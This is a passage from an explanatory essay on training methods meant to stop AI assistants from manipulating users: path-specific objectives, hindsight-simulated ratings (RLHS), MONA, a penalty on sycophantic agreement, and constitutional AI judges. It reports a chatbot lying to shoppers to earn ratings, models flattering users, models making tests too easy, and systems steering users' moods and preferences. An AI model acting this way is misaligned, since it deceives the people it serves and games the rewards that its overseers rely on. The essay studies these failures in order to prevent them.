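Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, developed a more general method. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what developers should want for it and if deliberate action on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. A path-specific objective counts the effects of an action on the reward, except those that pass through the delicate part. Let a be the action, ā a default action, and Z the delicate part. The system then maximises

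E[ U, with action a taken and Z set to Z_ā ]

where U is the usual total reward and Z_ā is the value that Z would have had under the default action.

Suppose Erin's mood is delicate and the default is a blank form. As before, a soothing reply gets a thumbs-up 90% of the time, but would get one only 50% of the time if Erin were in the mood that the blank form produces. Suppose a helpful reply gets a thumbs-up 70% of the time, and would get one 65% of the time in that mood. Ordinary training favours the soothing reply, by 90% to 70%, but the path-specific objective favours the helpful one, by 65% to 50%, because the soothing reply gets no credit for the mood it creates.

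This removes the instrumental control incentive on Erin's mood, but the assistant may still change her mood as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require stability, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but not when someone fumbles with it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves amid many influences, but they say that proving stability is an open challenge. Carroll and colleagues are more doubtful, and point out that the simulated recommender system in Farquhar and colleagues' paper does not appear to be stable.

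Developers would also have to estimate how Erin would rate a soothing reply in a mood that the reply did not produce. If they can measure mood, they could do this for a single reply by recording people's moods after a blank form, finding out how people in each mood rate the soothing reply, and combining the results. Over several replies, Erin's next message affects later ratings both directly, which the objective should count, and through her later mood, which it should not. No experiment can separate these two effects, so developers would need a causal model of how her moods develop, and errors in that model could bring the incentive back.

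### Ratings after simulated consequences

RLHS, the method that Liang and colleagues tested on shoppers, changes what raters know when they judge. RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A rater who judges advice straight away has to predict how it will turn out, and the adviser can influence that prediction. In simplified notation, let s be the true state of the shop, z the customer's state of mind after the conversation, and U(s, z) the benefit the customer can expect. The two kinds of rating then estimate

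immediate value = average of U(s, z) over what the customer believes about s

hindsight value = average of U(s, z) over what a separate world model predicts about s

The chatbot's words can change the customer's beliefs, but they cannot change the world model's predictions if that model never sees the conversation.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. On the shopping experiment's scale, an unsuitable television is worth −1 and a suitable one up to 1. If the chatbot lies and leaves the customer 90% sure that a television has 8K, the lie's immediate value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An honest answer leads to no purchase, which is worth 0, so immediate ratings reward the lie. In hindsight, the lie is worth −1. Even if a poor world model simulates the hindsight and gives the television a 30% chance of having 8K, the lie is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, still less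 than honesty. The simulation doesn't have to be accurate, as long as the chatbot cannot influence its errors.

In the experiments, each shop offered three products from one of ten categories, and every product had a price and eight features. Llama-3.1-70B played the customers, judged the conversations and simulated the outcomes. It produced 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation in each of three settings: shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on courses. The chatbots were versions of Llama with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

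Training the shopping chatbot on hindsight ratings raised its benefit to customers above zero, even when customers learned only part of the truth about what they had bought. Real shoppers also did better with this version than with the one trained on immediate ratings. The same training improved the model's scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, whereas training on immediate ratings lowered them.

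Because the two versions differed in what raters knew, this is good evidence that the assistant was earning reward from raters' false beliefs about outcomes in this setting. The remedy is also the only one here that has been tested directly on people. But the theory assumes that the customer's preferences stay fixed. If an assistant changes what someone wants, a rating given after the consequences will reflect the new wants, as under final reward. Influenced Bob could see every consequence of the content and still ask for more. The consequences of buying a television are also easier to simulate than those of following advice to leave a partner. After the April 2025 update, OpenAI promised to give weight to long-term satisfaction, which avoids the need for simulation but not the problem of changed wants.

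### One-step optimisation with a far-sighted overseer

MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), proposed by Sebastian Farquhar and co-authors at Google DeepMind in 2025, trains a system to choose each action only for the reward it receives at that step. That reward includes an overseer's judgment of how good the action is likely to be for the future. Training therefore cannot reinforce a plan merely because it led to high reward several steps later.

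This could help Bob after he has become a conspiracy theorist. With myopic reward alone, the system keeps showing him the content because he scores it 200 points above inaction. An overseer who expects him to recover could make the system stop by subtracting more than 200 points from the reward for showing it. The overseer would first have to decide that natural Bob's view should prevail, which privileged reward also requires.

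MONA protects against influence that is rewarded only after several steps, but it does not prevent a reply from persuading the overseer within one step. Standard RLHF already rewards one reply at a time, and developers could simply ask annotators to consider the consequences, so MONA would add little to it. MONA would matter more for an assistant trained over whole conversations or for retention, but the approval would still have to come from the overseer's own forecast. If developers trained a model of approval on how long users stayed with the latest version, repeated retraining could restore the long horizon that MONA is meant to remove.

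The researchers tested MONA on tasks such as writing tests for a program and then the program, where a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning can earn more reward by making the tests too easy. The results are evidence about exploiting a reward over several steps, but not about changing people's preferences.

### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower correction, which would stop RLHF from making a model more sycophantic while changing as little else as possible. Let π* be the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce and, as before, let p be the reference policy's probability of agreeing with a false belief. They look for the policy π closest to π*, as measured by D_KL(π ‖ π*), among those whose probability of agreeing is at most p.

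If π* already meets this limit, nothing needs to change. Otherwise, multiply the probability of each agreeing response under π* by e^(−η), rescale so that the probabilities sum to one, and choose η so that agreement returns to exactly p. The result is a policy π_η. For any other policy π,

D_KL(π ‖ π*) = D_KL(π ‖ π_η) + D_KL(π_η ‖ π*) + η · [P_η(agree) − P_π(agree)]

The first term on the right is never negative. The last term is also never negative if π meets the limit, because P_η(agree) equals p. So no permitted policy is closer to π* than π_η is.

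Since π* weights each response by e^(k·r), the new policy weights it by e^(k·(r − λA)), where λ = η/k. Developers could therefore produce it by running ordinary RLHF with λ subtracted from the score of every agreeing response. To find λ, let M₁ and M₀ be the averages of e^(k·r) over the reference policy's agreeing and correcting responses. Agreement stays at p when

p · e^(−kλ) · M₁ / (p · e^(−kλ) · M₁ + (1 − p) · M₀) = p

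which simplifies to e^(−kλ) · M₁ = M₀. The penalty is therefore

λ = max{0, (1/k) · log(M₁ / M₀)}

If every agreeing response scores 1 and every correcting response scores 0, the penalty λ is 1, and agreement stays at 0.40 instead of rising to 0.64. The penalty can depend on k. In the earlier case where a tenth of correcting responses scored 5 and the rest 0, λ is about 0.21 at k = 0.2. It is zero at k = 1 because training already favours correction. The penalty does not change the relative probabilities of any two agreeing responses or any two correcting ones, so the model keeps what it learned about tone or clarity within each group.

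Computing a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the penalties might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts. The single penalty limits agreement only on average. Suppose that the reference policy agrees half the time on every prompt, k is 1, and agreeing responses score 2 points higher than other responses on half the prompts and the same on the rest. A single penalty of 1 would keep average agreement at 50%, but agreement would rise to 73% on the first half of the prompts and fall to 27% on the rest.

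The method depends on a reliable agreement detector. Developers could use a language model as a judge, train a small classifier, or read agreement from the model's internal activity. Agreement is hard to detect because users often imply their beliefs, and a neutral answer can look much like a soft endorsement. Training against an imperfect detector will favour endorsements the detector misses, just as Williams and colleagues' filter stopped false booking confirmations but let through talk of monkeys. The system also has to know that the user's belief is false, or it will penalise agreement with people who are right.

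Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who found that subtracting a similar agreement signal from the reward made best-of-N selection less sycophantic. That supports the claim that rewarding agreement drives sycophancy, but it remains untested whether the minimal penalty preserves the other benefits of RLHF. The penalty also only keeps sycophancy at the reference policy's level, so a model that became sycophantic during supervised fine-tuning would stay that way.

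### Written principles and AI judges

If people's ratings reward flattery, developers could stop using them. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a language model judges responses against written principles. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for this kind of feedback, since it doesn't necessarily inherit annotators' biases.

This could stop the assistant from being rewarded for changing users. If Erin's mood has no effect on the judge, the assistant gets no extra reward for making her feel guilty. Developers can also give an AI judge facts that Erin lacks, such as the true deadline for complaints.

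However, the policy can still gain by misleading an AI judge. In the shopping experiment, the immediate ratings that rewarded lies about 8K televisions came from a language model playing a customer. It knew only what the chatbot had said, and it rewarded false claims as a misled person might. The difference came from whether the rater knew the outcome, rather than whether it was a human or an AI. An AI judge told to predict users' satisfaction would also bring back the incentive to influence them.

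Written principles can also contain the bias, like the line in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' rubric for social harmony that discouraged correcting users. But developers can read a rubric and remove such a line before training, which they cannot do with a preference hidden in thousands of clicks. However, principles reflect their authors' view of a good answer and may miss what a particular user wants. In the dynamic-reward model, they are a privileged reward, and their authors decide whose judgment to use.

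Automatic checks avoid raters altogether, but they cannot judge tact or emotional support, where influence on the user is the greater worry.

### Influence that people want

Removing every incentive to influence people would make some assistants much less useful. A student may want a tutor to make mathematics interesting, and someone may use a therapy chatbot to change how they think.

The strictest objectives can block influence that helps people. Constrained real-time reward would forbid a tutor from making a student like harder problems. ParetoUD would allow it only if a student who now hates algebra also rated the course, by their current preferences, as better than doing nothing. If Charlie endorses his unhealthy thoughts when he signs up for therapy, ParetoUD could rule the therapy out, even if he would be grateful for it at every later point.

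A path-specific objective is more flexible, because developers choose which parts of a person to treat as delicate. An AI tutor could earn reward for improving a student's knowledge but not for changing the student's political views or attachment to the tutor. An independent exam could measure the knowledge, so the student's fondness for the tutor would not raise the reward. Therapy is harder to divide this way, because treatment is often meant to change a patient's moods and beliefs.

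Developers could also ask users for consent in advance. Alice asked her assistant to refuse later requests for unhealthy food. If the objective used her judgment at the time she asked, the assistant would refuse as she wished, but it would keep refusing even if she later changed her mind for good reasons. This is the lock-in that initial reward can cause. A time limit, or a regular review with someone other than the assistant, would reduce that risk, but someone would still have to decide whether Alice's later request for fast food was a lapse or a considered change of mind.
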